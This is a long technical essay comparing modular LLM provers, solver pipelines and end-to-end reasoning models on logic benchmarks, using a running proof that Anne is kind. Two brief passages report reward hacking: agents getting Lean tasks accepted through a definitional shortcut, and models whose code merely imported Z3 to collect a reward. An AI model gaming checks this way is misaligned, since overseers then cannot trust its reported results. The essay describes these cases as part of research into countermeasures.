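A dedicated verifier can help a system write valid proof steps. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) describes a system in which one model writes the steps, given the statement to be proved, and a separate neural network scores each step for validity. The researchers judged 100 steps from each of three systems by hand and found that 43% were valid for EntailmentWriter, 65% for the new system without the verifier-guided search, and 77% for the new system with it.

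People can also check each step, since it lists its premises. Creswell and colleagues suggest that someone who spots a wrong conclusion could correct it and rerun only the later steps. They propose verifiers as further work, to keep false conclusions out of the stored facts.

Better models may remove many of the remaining errors, but they also reduce the practical reason for having modules. When Kazemi and colleagues replaced PaLM 540B with a version about a ninth of the size, fact check and rule selection became much less accurate. They suggest splitting such tasks further for weak models and less finely for strong ones. But merging modules puts more of the problem into each call, and a single call contains all of it, including the question. The protection that comes from withholding the question is then lost, so confidence in the proof has to come from checking its steps.

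## The case for separating the reasoner from the checker

If confidence in a proof comes from checking its steps, how a system found those steps hardly matters. A proof that Anne is kind is equally good whether a single model found it by chance or four cooperating modules built it, provided that a small, trusted program confirms every step. People who take this view can give up modular provers and still require proofs.

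In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are suited to writing formal proofs that code is correct, because it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. This reliance on a checker predates language models. Designers of theorem provers call it the de Bruijn criterion, which *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) gives as the requirement that a small checker guarantee the correctness of the mathematics in a system.

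### How a proof checker works

A checker needs the rule base and the proof in a fixed format, with R2, for example, as Rough(x) ∧ Big(x) → Red(x). It then works through the proof from the top and does four things at each step:

1. It looks up the cited lines. Each must be a given fact, a given rule or a step that it has already accepted. If a line is missing, it rejects the step.
2. It puts "Anne" in place of x in the cited rule and looks for each of the rule's conditions among the other cited lines. If a condition has no match, it rejects the step.
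3. It compares the rule's conclusion with the sentence that the step states. If they differ, it rejects the step.
4. Otherwise it accepts the step, and later steps may cite it.

The checker rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Otherwise, it compares the last step with the question. The table shows this procedure applied to Anne's proof and to a copy whose last step uses an invented rule, R5, "big people are kind".

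| Step | Look-up | Conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anne is rough (F1, R1) | Both given | Cold: F1 | Accept |
| 2. Anne is red (step 1, F2, R2) | Step 1 accepted, others given | Rough: step 1. Big: F2 | Accept |
| 3. Anne is kind (step 2, R3) | Step 2 accepted, R3 given | Red: step 2 | Accept |
| 3, in the copy. Anne is kind (F2, R5) | No R5 in the rule base | Not reached | Reject |

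The checker rejects the copy even though its last sentence is true, because it checks the argument, not the conclusion. It would still reject the copy if the invented rule were disguised. If the last step cited R3 instead of R5, it would fail because R3 requires Anne to be red and F2 establishes only that she is big. If "big people are kind" were a separate step, it would fail because there are no lines it could cite from which it follows.

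### Why checking is easier than finding

Anne's proof has seven citations, so the checker does seven look-ups. Adding ten thousand distractor rules would not change that number, but a system that has to find the proof must first work out which rules matter.

How much work the checker has to do depends on whether each proof step cites the earlier steps that justify it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) compares two formats for proofs that a logical formula has no solution. In the DRAT format, a step states a new clause, and the checker has to search for the earlier clauses that justify it. In the LRAT format, the step also lists those clauses in order, so the checker does no searching and stays small enough for researchers to verify.

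*Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) concerns a proof about the smallest networks of comparisons that can sort a list. A program had found the proof through a very large search, logging about 70 million successful intermediate results in a 27 GB file. Using that log, an independent checker confirmed the result in just over six hours without repeating the search.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that in richer logics, a program can always check whether a given text is a proof of a given sentence, but no program can decide for every sentence whether a proof exists.

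The gap is much narrower for generated rule bases. A conventional program can instantly derive everything that follows from Anne's two facts and four rules. Once the rules are in formal logic, there is little reason to have a language model do the deduction, so solver pipelines use a conventional program for that step.

### What has to be trusted

The checker's verdict depends only on the rule base and the text of the proof, so the proof's author need not be honest, competent or consistent. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) gives three conditions under which a proof is valid even if the language model hallucinated along the way: the theorem was entered correctly, a person has confirmed that the formal premises and conclusion mean the same as the informal ones, and the proof assistant accepts the formal proof.

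That moves the trust to the checker, so its size matters. The theorem prover HOL Light has a checking core, or kernel, of several hundred lines. Lean, the proof assistant used in most recent work with language models, has a kernel of about 5,000 lines, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026). That paper treats the rest of Lean as untrusted, including the parts that search for proofs, because the kernel re-checks whatever they produce.

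Small programs can still have bugs. Philipp, who had AI agents build verified checkers, found that three existing proof checkers and five solvers had faults that could make them accept something false. Training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for exploiting such faults. Lean can also accept a task without a real proof when the checker has no bug. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a case in which a group of research agents got 34 of 71 tasks accepted this way, through a shortcut in a definition. Philipp's precautions include using two separately written checkers for most proof formats, freezing specifications after review, and listing everything a user still has to trust.

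Prover9, which several of the systems below rely on, is a program that searches for proofs rather than a small checker. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) used Prover9 to find the proofs and a separate program called Ivy, which cannot create proofs, to check each step. A system that accepts Prover9's proofs without a separate check relies on more code than the de Bruijn criterion allows, though it takes far less on trust than a system that relies on a language model.

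### Translate everything and let the solver decide

In Logic-LM, the solver pipeline by Pan and colleagues, the language model translates a rule base into facts, rules and a query. The Pyke solver then applies forward and backward chaining to them, and a result interpreter turns its output into an answer. For true-or-false questions, the interpreter can be a fixed rule.

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, use Prover9 instead. Prover9 proves a statement by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. For Anne it would go roughly like this:

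1. Assume that Anne is not kind. By R3, she is not red.
2. By R2, she is not both rough and big. F2 makes her big, so she is not rough.
3. By R1, she is not cold. This contradicts F1, so Anne is kind.

LINC has the language model translate each problem ten times, runs Prover9 on every translation and takes the most common answer. Since the prover behaves the same way each time, the vote can correct only stray translation errors, not an error that most of the ten translations share. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter before the vote. The model drafts a plan for mapping the text to logic, then writes the program. The system discards any program that supports no answer or more than one, but it keeps a program with a mistranslated rule if that program still supports a single answer.

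For "Anne is quiet", Prover9 can prove neither the statement nor its negation, and LINC answers "uncertain". No list of steps backs that answer, but two solutions to the facts and rules could serve as a certificate. As Philipp notes, when a formula has a solution, a solver can return it for anyone to check. In one solution here, Anne is cold, big, rough, red and kind, and neither green nor quiet. The other is the same except that she is quiet. All the facts and rules hold in both, so they don't determine whether she is quiet. A small program could confirm this by testing each fact and rule against both solutions.

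### Check the model's own steps

Canoğlu and Qara (2026) object in *Prove What You Can* that one bad formula in a solver pipeline can ruin the translation of an entire problem. Their system, Hybrid Reasoning, leaves the deduction to the language model and uses Prover9 to test it piece by piece.

Suppose the model gets Anne's rule base and the statement that she is kind. It returns a list of derivations, each with the premises or earlier derivations that support it, and a verdict of true, false or uncertain. It might derive that Anne is rough from F1 and R1, and that she is red from that result, F2 and R2, but then stop and answer "uncertain". Canoğlu and Qara found that models often propose sound steps but stop before they reach the conclusion.

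The system then translates each derivation separately, and Prover9 tests whether the cited support entails the claim. Both derivations pass. The system discards any derivation that fails or that it cannot translate, and does not count it against the model. Because the verdict was "uncertain", Prover9 next tries to prove from the original premises and the validated derivations that Anne is kind, and then that she is not. It proves that she is kind using R3, so the answer changes to "true".

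Like the inference module of Selection-Inference, Prover9 receives only the selected premises, but it is also given the conclusion, which it can reject. Unlike the checker described above, it allows a step to combine several rules as long as the cited lines entail the result. It rejected 2.8% of steps that applied a single rule, and between 21.5% and 28.7% of those that compressed several inferences or asserted a paraphrase.

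The validation affects the answers. When Canoğlu and Qara let unvalidated derivations into the final attempt as well, the system changed 89 correct "uncertain" verdicts to wrong ones, compared with 19 when it used only validated derivations.

A verdict of "true" or "false", however, stands whatever Prover9 finds. If the model answered "true" because big people are kind, Prover9 would reject that derivation, but the system would still answer "true". Canoğlu and Qara tried letting the prover overrule such verdicts. It overturned only 10 to 15 of 2,500 and did slightly more harm than good. Keeping the restriction is therefore sensible if the aim is accuracy, but it leaves many answers without a certificate. Canoğlu and Qara acknowledge this and recommend that users who need a certificate translate the whole problem. For other users, the share of steps that pass gives a rough indication of how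 far to trust the verdict.

### Have the model write the whole formal proof

In the arrangement closest to Kleppmann's, a single model writes the entire proof in a formal language and a checker accepts or rejects it. With Anne's facts and rules stated in Lean, a complete proof that she is kind fits on one line:

`R3 Anne (R2 Anne (R1 Anne F1) F2)`

The innermost bracket applies R1 to Anne and F1, which proves that she is rough. R2 combines that proof with F2 to prove that she is red, and R3 uses that result to prove that she is kind. Without F2, R2 would lack an input and Lean would reject the line. Someone or something still has to translate the facts and rules into Lean.

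Lean is a large language to learn, but simpler proof languages exist. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) have models write proofs in a notation small enough to explain in a short prompt. The problems are already stated in symbols, so they need no translation, and the checker tolerates minor errors of form and reports the first real error.

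Mathematicians already separate the reasoner from the checker. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI stated its recent results fully in Lean, while another team published three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. Systems for rule bases are often less strict. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its model up to three chances to repair a rejected Lean proof, but falls back on the model's own unproved answer if none succeeds.

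### Logic programs as trainers

Solvers and checkers can also help train a model. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, survey systems in which a logic program generates correct derivations and a language model learns to imitate them. More recent work uses such programs to score the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning.

SAT-RL, from Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trains models to use solvers. The training puzzles come from a program that starts with a logical formula and puts it into words. The model writes code that calls a solver, reads the output and answers yes or no. Its reward has four parts:

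- 0.1 for an answer in the required format;
- 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer;
- 0.1 if the last piece of solver code runs and uses the solver that the task specified;
- 1 if the formula in that code is equivalent to the one behind the puzzle.

Under the second part, a guess on a yes-or-no question scores slightly less than zero on average, so a model that can only guess does better by answering that it doesn't know. For the last part, the solver Z3 looks for a case in which the two formulas disagree. Suppose the model mistranslates R2 as "people who are rough or big are red". Somebody who is big but neither rough nor red satisfies the real rule and breaks the mistranslated one, so Z3 would find the difference and the model would lose the point. The test needs the correct formula, so it works for training puzzles but not for a new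 text.

Without the equivalence reward, some of the model's code only imported Z3 and printed a message saying so, which was enough to earn the 0.1 reward for code that runs. The share of formulas that matched the puzzle fell from 94% to 80.6%, while accuracy fell by only six points. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes a similar precaution, an extra reward term to stop a model from printing the answer instead of programming the problem.

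*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to reward individual steps of a proof. Each step states the lines it cites, the rule of logic it applies and its conclusion. The solver tests whether the cited lines could be true while the conclusion is false. A malformed step scores 0, a well-formed step whose conclusion does not follow scores 0.1, one whose conclusion follows but which misuses the named rule or makes no progress scores 0.3, and a fully valid one scores 1. Later steps cannot use a conclusion that failed, and steps get no credit for the final answer if it does not depend on them.

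This addresses the weakness of answer-only training, where an attempt that invented the rule "big people are kind" received the same reward as a valid proof. Here, a step that went straight from F2 to "Anne is kind" would score 0.1, while each step of the valid proof would score 1. But the method requires premises already written in both formal logic and English. Chen and colleagues reward Lean proofs in a similar way. Their model generates arguments for the statement, for its negation and for "unknown", and Lean checks the first two. The argument for "unknown" has no formal proof, so its reward depends on the known answer and on consistency with the rest of the response.

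A model trained against a checker probably writes valid proofs more often, but each new proof still needs checking because the training doesn't guarantee that it will be valid.

### What "obsolete" would mean

One objection is that many of these systems are modular too. Olausson and colleagues call LINC "modular" in their abstract, Pan and colleagues divide Logic-LM into three modules, and Hybrid Reasoning runs in three fixed stages. If such systems prove worth keeping, it seems odd to call modular reasoners obsolete.

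The objection is right about the word "modular", which covers at least two kinds of division. Selection-Inference, LAMBADA and LogicTree divide the deduction among several language-model calls. LINC uses a language model to read the English and a separate program, a solver, to do the deduction. Better language models could make the first division unnecessary, since one call may now do what several did. They would make the second unnecessary only if they also became as reliable at deduction as a solver, or if nobody needed the solver's assurance.

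Without the conventional program, LINC would have no answers at all. Hybrid Reasoning would keep its verdicts of "true" and "false" but lose its corrections to "uncertain". A model that writes a whole Lean proof would give the same answer, but without the assurance that the checker provides. Such a model is still an end-to-end reasoner, and the checker serves more as an audit of the proof than as a module in the reasoning.

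Sutton's argument against building human ideas of reasoning into programs also applies less to a checker, because more computation does not make its definition of a valid step out of date. The checker contains only that definition and no method for finding proofs.

This position doesn't rule out modular provers either. LogicTree records how it derived each fact, and after translation that record could go to the same checker as a single model's proof. The modules would then be one way of producing proofs, and they would be obsolete if a single model produced acceptable proofs at least as often for the same money.

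## Which approach gets more answers right on standard rule bases

By 2025, large end-to-end reasoning models answered nearly every ProofWriter and PrOntoQA question correctly, and adding a solver raised their accuracy by about two percentage points at most. Smaller models still gain a good deal from outside help, especially on ProverQA. These results count correct labels, as most published comparisons do. Nobody appears to have measured which approach produces more acceptable proofs for the same money.

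Few recent tests include modular provers. LogicTree beat two reasoning-trained models in 2025, but both were small, and no published test from 2026 appears to compare a modular prover with a full-size reasoning model. The newer studies test solver pipelines and hybrids. They provide good evidence of how much single models have improved, but only indirect evidence on whether splitting up the deduction still helps.

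### LogicTree against o1-mini and o3-mini

He and Roy tested LogicTree on 1,790 questions from five datasets. They took 600 from the depth-5, open-world part of ProofWriter and 600 from ParaRules, for which crowd workers reworded similar problems in more natural English. The rest came from RobustLR, LogicNLI and a later version of PrOntoQA. RobustLR tests whether a system can handle logically equivalent and contrasting rules, while each LogicNLI problem has many premises and only one route to the proof. They checked every proof by hand.

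The table gives average proof accuracy, in percent, with three ordinary language models that had no long-reasoning training.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, prompted to reason step by step | 51.2 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| Selection-Inference | 55.8 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| LAMBADA | 65.5 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| LogicTree | 75.7 | 95.6 | 93.2 |

Working alone, o3-mini averaged about 88% at medium effort and o1-mini about 84.5%. GPT-4o inside LogicTree therefore beat them by 7.6 and 11.1 points.

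The base model mattered about as much as the modules. With GPT-4o-mini, LogicTree finished about 12 points behind o3-mini. Not every modular design helped, either. With GPT-4o, Selection-Inference did slightly worse than a single call to the model. He and Roy attribute this to Selection-Inference starting each round from all the premises instead of its latest result, so that many of its inferences fail or repeat earlier ones.

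The ProofWriter failures were of three kinds: too little exploration, wrong derivations and invented premises. LogicTree with GPT-4o failed on only 3% of the ProofWriter questions. It had far fewer failures from too little exploration than the single models, and none from invented premises.

In one published example of too little exploration, the question is whether the cat eats the bald eagle. The eagle chases the cat. If anything chases the cat, the cat chases the dog, and anything that chases the dog eats the bald eagle, so two steps are enough to prove that the cat does. He and Roy think that o1-mini and o3-mini did worse at logic than at coding and mathematics because so many rules could apply at each point and because irrelevant premises distracted them.

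The comparison favored LogicTree. Its modules had worked examples from each dataset's training questions, while the reasoning models got the same prompt for all five datasets. LogicTree also made about 20 model calls per question, with a limit of 80. Because OpenAI hides these models' chains of thought, He and Roy could grade only the visible answer. If o3-mini found a valid proof but left out a step in the written answer, its answer was marked wrong. Its label accuracy may have been well above 88%, so that figure can't be compared directly with the label scores in later studies.

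### How quickly single models improved

The timing of the test also matters. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested three leading models from each of three dates (December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025) on PrOntoQA questions. They generated 300 questions of one to three steps, with distractors and statements that are false in the real world, and tried six prompts.

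The 2023 models usually answered only "true" or "false" unless the prompt told them to reason. Most of the 2024 models reasoned without being told, but when the prompts asked for reasoning, they did hardly better than GPT-4 had. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), an earlier paper, covered only those two generations. The stall ended with reasoning training, and in June 2025 o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly perfect scores. Memorized answers probably don't explain these scores, because the PrOntoQA program generates new questions on demand.

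He and Roy's two reasoning models date from September 2024 and January 2025, so LogicTree's win came just before full-size single models reached this level. But three-step questions are easy, and a model with a near-perfect score on them may do worse on ProofWriter at depth 5.

### Large models with and without a solver

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-5. Each model answered 600 depth-5 ProofWriter questions and 500 five-step PrOntoQA questions without a solver, given only a short instruction to think step by step. Each then translated the same questions for a solver. Both approaches got one pass, with no repairs or voting, and if a translation would not run, the program picked an answer at random. They also repeated the runs without a solver, adding worked examples to the prompt.

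On PrOntoQA every model scored 100% every way. The ProofWriter scores, in percent of correct labels and averaged over three runs, were:

| Model | Alone | Alone, with worked examples | With a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.9 | 97.3 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 98.7 |

The solver raised Gemini's score by 2.2 points, or about 13 questions in 600, and GPT-5's by less than the normal variation between runs. With worked examples, GPT-5 alone did better than any of the solver pipelines. DeepSeek had warned that such examples make R1 worse, but they made little difference here.

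Earlier pipelines gained much more on the same part of ProofWriter. Logic-LM gained 11.6 points over chain of thought with GPT-4. CLOVER, which translates sentences piece by piece and then checks the translation, gained 18.7 with GPT-4o, and LINC gained 26 with GPT-4. The gap closed mainly because the models alone now get at least 96%. Wang and colleagues also left out extras that the earlier systems used, such as repair loops or voting, but this can't explain much of the difference, because their pipeline already scored 98.7% and perfect repairs could have added only another 1.3 points.

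All four pipelines scored within a tenth of a point of one another. This suggests that they failed on mostly the same few questions, perhaps because of how the solver or the translation scheme handles them rather than because each model made its own translation errors.

The single models' mistakes look more like careless reading. In one ProofWriter problem, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that Bob is green. It then assumed that a person can have only one colour, concluded that Bob is not white and answered "false". No rule makes colours exclusive, and the correct answer was "unknown".

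### Smaller models with a theorem prover

Canoğlu and Qara found much larger gains for Hybrid Reasoning, in which Prover9 checks the model's steps and retries the questions the model labels uncertain. They tested five models on 225 ProofWriter questions, spread evenly over depths 1 to 5, and on 210 of the hardest ProverQA questions, which need six to nine steps. On average, the hybrid raised label accuracy from 87.0% to 96.8% on ProofWriter and from 65.0% to 78.8% on ProverQA. The models alone averaged 99.5% on PrOntoQA, which left almost no room for improvement.

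If these models had run with their long reasoning switched off, the result would say little about end-to-end reasoning models. It was on for at least four of the five, but not at full strength for all of them. Canoğlu and Qara fixed one setting per model and used it for every method:

| Model | Reasoning setting | ProofWriter, alone | ProofWriter, hybrid | ProverQA, alone | ProverQA, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
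| GPT-5 Nano | High effort | 96.0 | 98.7 | 59.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | High effort | 87.1 | 96.4 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Thinking enabled | 93.8 | 96.9 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | Low effort | 85.3 | 96.9 | 63.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Provider's default | 72.9 | 95.1 | 59.0 | 78.1 |

Gemini Flash-Lite probably did little hidden reasoning at its default setting. It scored 53.3% on ProofWriter when prompted for only a label, and almost 20 points higher when prompted to write a short explanation first. GPT-5 Nano scored about 96% with either prompt, as one would expect of a model that reasons at length before starting its visible answer.

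Differences in reasoning effort account for much of the ProofWriter gap. The hybrid gained an average of 17 points with Grok and Gemini, but only 5 with the three models that ran at high effort or with thinking enabled. The gains with GPT-5 Nano and Qwen were too small to be statistically significant, but DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 9.3 points despite its high effort. On ProverQA, the same three models still gained about 11 points on average, so more reasoning did not make the prover redundant there.

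Most of these are cheap, fast versions of their makers' models, which limits what the study can show about the strongest ones. The "chain of thought" baseline is a prompt that asks for a short written explanation before the label, on top of any hidden reasoning, and this request lowered some models' scores. Without it, Qwen scored 76.2% on ProverQA instead of 71.9%, and Grok scored 71.9% instead of 63.8%. The hybrid's lead with Qwen shrinks from 6.7 points to 2.4 when the baseline is the prompt without this request.

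The gains also don't support splitting a deduction among language-model calls, because most of the improvement came from giving Prover9, a conventional theorem prover, a second try. Canoğlu and Qara tested a version in which Prover9 retried the uncertain questions from the original premises alone, without the model's proposed steps. Accuracy on ProverQA still rose from 65.0% to 77.0%, compared with 78.8% for the full system. On ProofWriter, this simpler version did slightly better than the full system, as did translating the whole problem and having Prover9 do all the reasoning.

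### What ProverQA takes for granted

Current models score much lower on ProverQA than on ProofWriter or PrOntoQA, and the number of steps is only part of the reason. Wang and colleagues generated new problems with ProverQA's method. On problems with three to five steps, the end-to-end approach got 90.0% right and the solver pipeline got 90.7%, both well below their scores on ProofWriter problems of similar length. On problems with six to nine steps, the scores were 78.7% and 84.0%.

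Nearly all the errors are answers of "uncertain" to statements that can be proved or disproved. On the six-to-nine-step problems, the end-to-end approach was right on 97% of the questions whose answer was "uncertain", but on only 73% of the true statements and 59% of the false ones. Canoğlu and Qara found the same tendency on ProverQA, where the models answered "uncertain" to 47% of the statements that could be proved or disproved and gave the opposite label to only 1.4%.

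The models often stopped too soon, but in some cases "uncertain" is a defensible answer. In one ProverQA problem about an animal called Forest, the official answer depends on a rule that applies to "any snake" that is stealthy or agile, but no premise states that Forest is a snake. The story is about snakes, and the dataset's program treats every character in it as a snake. Canoğlu and Qara examined GPT-5 Nano's formalization of the problem and found that Prover9 could reach the official answer only after they added the missing information about Forest.

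This convention may also have biased Wang and colleagues' comparison. Their instructions for translating ProverQA-style problems included a rule to drop such category words, so that "if a writer expresses well" would apply to anybody. Their prompt for the end-to-end models lacked this rule and included the warning that "only explicit premises can be used". A model that followed this warning strictly would lose points that the solver pipeline kept. The prompts may explain some of the 5.3-point gap at six to nine steps, though nobody has measured how much. Wang and colleagues caution that problems built from formal logic may suit solvers, and they describe the solver's advantage as an upper bound. But they also discarded problems on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which probably removed some that single models find hard.

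The hybrid's ProverQA score is also flawed. ProverQA's generator uses "either ... or" to mean exactly one of the two, but the translation sometimes allowed both, which could make the premises contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Prover9 would then prove whatever the system submitted first, which was always that the statement is true. Canoğlu and Qara traced 41 of the 52 wrong corrections across their datasets to contradictory premises. Another 28 corrections also came from contradictions and were right only because the answer happened to be "true". If the system had left the labels unchanged in such cases, its ProverQA accuracy would have been 1.5 points lower.

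### Same model, different prompt

A pipeline's setup can matter more than the choice of approach. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ProofWriter, GPT-5 Nano scored 98.8% alone but only 45.0% with a solver. In Canoğlu and Qara's tests, the same model scored 99.1% when it translated the whole problem for Prover9.

The two studies used different samples of ProofWriter, but that can hardly explain a 54-point difference. Canoğlu and Qara ran the model at high effort and let it try once more when a translation was unusable, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt and then had the program guess. With three possible labels, guessing is right a third of the time. The program would score about 45% if fewer than a fifth of the translations ran, all of those gave the right answer, and it guessed the rest. Neither study's score measures the general value of a solver, because both depend on how the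 model was run and how failed translations were handled.

A single model can also be prompted to do some of what separate modules do. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) uses worked examples to teach one model a procedure much like Selection-Inference. In the Anne example, the model would number the premises and keep a list of known facts. It would then write that F1 and R1 give "Anne is rough", add this to the list, and continue until it could answer the question. The model does all of this in one call and sees the question throughout.

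On depth-5 ProofWriter questions, this format beat ordinary chain of thought by 15 to 22 points with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The result was comparable to DetermLR's, which makes many calls to the much larger GPT-4. So some of the gains that researchers have credited to separate modules may have come from spelling out a good procedure. It isn't clear that this carries over to large reasoning models, which have learned their own procedures and have much less room to improve. On FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems, the strict format did worse than ordinary chain of thought with some models. Nguyen and colleagues explain that ordinary chain of thought can use outside knowledge on these problems, such as the fact that a famous tennis player is an athlete.

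### What the answers cost

Of these studies, only McGinness and Baumgartner's measured computation for both approaches. They ran three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters on an ordinary desktop graphics card to translate PrOntoQA questions for the solver Z3. With Z3, the models were nearly perfect. They were more accurate than DeepSeek R1 working alone and needed about 20% of its computation. Z3 took no more than 10 milliseconds per problem. These results are a strong argument for using a solver pipeline to process large numbers of short, regular rule bases, however accurate the largest models are.

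Low cost is not an argument for modular provers, which use the language model for every step. With GPT-4o, LogicTree averaged 9.5 calls per question on ParaRules, 23.5 on ProofWriter and 45.6 on LogicNLI. Without its ranking of facts and rules, which takes almost no compute, it would have needed about twice as many on ProofWriter. Because the steps of o1-mini and o3-mini are hidden, He and Roy left both models out of this count, so their results don't show whether 23 short calls to GPT-4o cost more or less than one long call to o3-mini.

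Canoğlu and Qara do not report how much computation the hybrid uses either. It needs one call to propose the steps, then a translation of each step (4.4 per question on average, outside PrOntoQA), and more calls if the first answer is "uncertain". They did not give the single models an equal amount of extra computation, for example by taking a vote over several attempts.

### A fair test

A test of whether the modules themselves help would need to run the same reasoning model alone and inside a modular prover, on the same budget, and score the proofs. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions.

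| Comparison | Same base model | Same budget | Proofs scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicTree and a single GPT-4o call (He and Roy) | Yes | No | Yes |
| LogicTree and o3-mini (He and Roy) | No | No | Yes |
| Large models with and without a solver (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | One pass each | No |
| Smaller models with and without the hybrid (Canoğlu and Qara) | Yes | No | No |

Zhang and colleagues come closer in some respects. They trained single models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to write checkable proofs and compared them on ProverQA with two multi-call systems running on the same base models. They reported correct answers and verified proofs separately, and the trained models' reasoning passed verification more often. But neither multi-call system was a modular prover like LogicTree. One uses a solver for the deduction, and the other uses language-model calls to verify steps. The single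 models were also trained on ProverQA, while the multi-call systems had no additional training, and every problem came with its premises already in formal logic.

A better test could run LogicTree with the same model, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, in every module and compare it with that model alone. The token count should include hidden reasoning. If LogicTree used more tokens, the single model could use the difference for further attempts. Both would need equally good worked examples and the same explanation of the dataset's conventions, such as whether Forest counts as a snake. The rule bases should be new, and a solver should confirm that each label follows from the text as written.

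Both systems would then have to give their proofs as lists of steps with citations, which a proof checker would accept or reject. Proofs matter here because strong models now get nearly the same label scores. The four models that Wang and colleagues tested on their own scored within about two points of one another on ProofWriter. In one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof tests, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 60% and o3-mini 31%. Those problems are in symbols and are not ProofWriter questions, but they show that proof scores can differ much more than label scores. Questions whose answer is "unknown" would need a separate score.

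The questions would also have to be hard enough to reveal a difference. On 600 ProofWriter questions, a system that scores 98.7% makes eight mistakes. To show a statistically significant improvement at the usual 5% level, a rival would have to correct at least six of those eight mistakes without making any new ones.

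## What happens when rule bases get deeper and larger

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA stop at depth 5, where a model that gets one step in a hundred wrong still scores well. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 that go much deeper show large drops in accuracy when models work without tools.

### Compounding error

The argument that errors compound over a long chain of modules also applies to a single model. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that is 95% for 5 steps and 82% for 20. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the familiar form of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied it in 2023 to every token a language model writes.

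*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves the equation for length instead. A model with per-step accuracy p has probability s of completing a task of ln s / ln p steps. For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the reachable proof ten times as long, so a model that fails at some depth may need only a small improvement to succeed there.

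Real models depart from the formula because they can correct their mistakes and their accuracy per step changes over a long task. On a true-or-false question, a model whose proof goes wrong also has an even chance of guessing the right answer, which would raise the 82% to 91%.

If n stands for depth, the formula underestimates the problem for branching proofs, which can have many more steps than levels. If every rule has two conditions and each condition needs a rule of its own, a proof of depth 20 has more than a million steps.

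*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding a "useful null model" rather than a confirmed law. It describes tasks that either go fine or go badly wrong, with no reliable way to predict which.

### Prolog programs to depth 22

In October 2026, Al-Negheimish and colleagues published PROLONG, a test that makes long deductions as simple as possible. In its notation, Anne's R2 would be `red(X) :- rough(X), big(X).` A generator starts from the statement to be proved and writes one rule that concludes it. It then writes a rule for each of that rule's conditions, and so on until it reaches facts. Only one rule leads to each conclusion, so a solver never has to choose between rules or backtrack. The programs contain no negation or loops.

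To make an unprovable query, the generator copies the facts for different objects and spoils one of them, then shuffles all the lines. The test has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, each with one provable and one unprovable query, for a total of 2,400 questions. Random guessing scores 50%.

The programs grow quickly with depth. The table gives medians, with the time that the interpreter SWI-Prolog needs for a provable query.

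| Depth | Rules | Tokens of text | Prolog time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 351 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 95 | 2,543 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 666 | 17,059 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 45,870 | 0.34 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 62,071 | 0.42 |

All eight reasoning models began near 100% accuracy, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20.

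That 67% is more impressive than it looks. If GPT-5.5 solved some of the questions and guessed the rest with 50% accuracy, it solved about 34% of all the questions. The proofs need every rule in the program, so solving 34% would require about 99.94% accuracy on each of the 1,820 rule applications.

GPT-5.5 probably did not work through every step, however. Four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. At depth 22 that leaves about eight tokens per rule, hardly enough to write out each inference. The output limit was 64,000 tokens for most models and 82,000 for the Qwen models. The researchers note that a higher limit might raise scores, and the Qwen3.5 models did run out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10. But the limit can't explain the failures of models that stopped far short of it.

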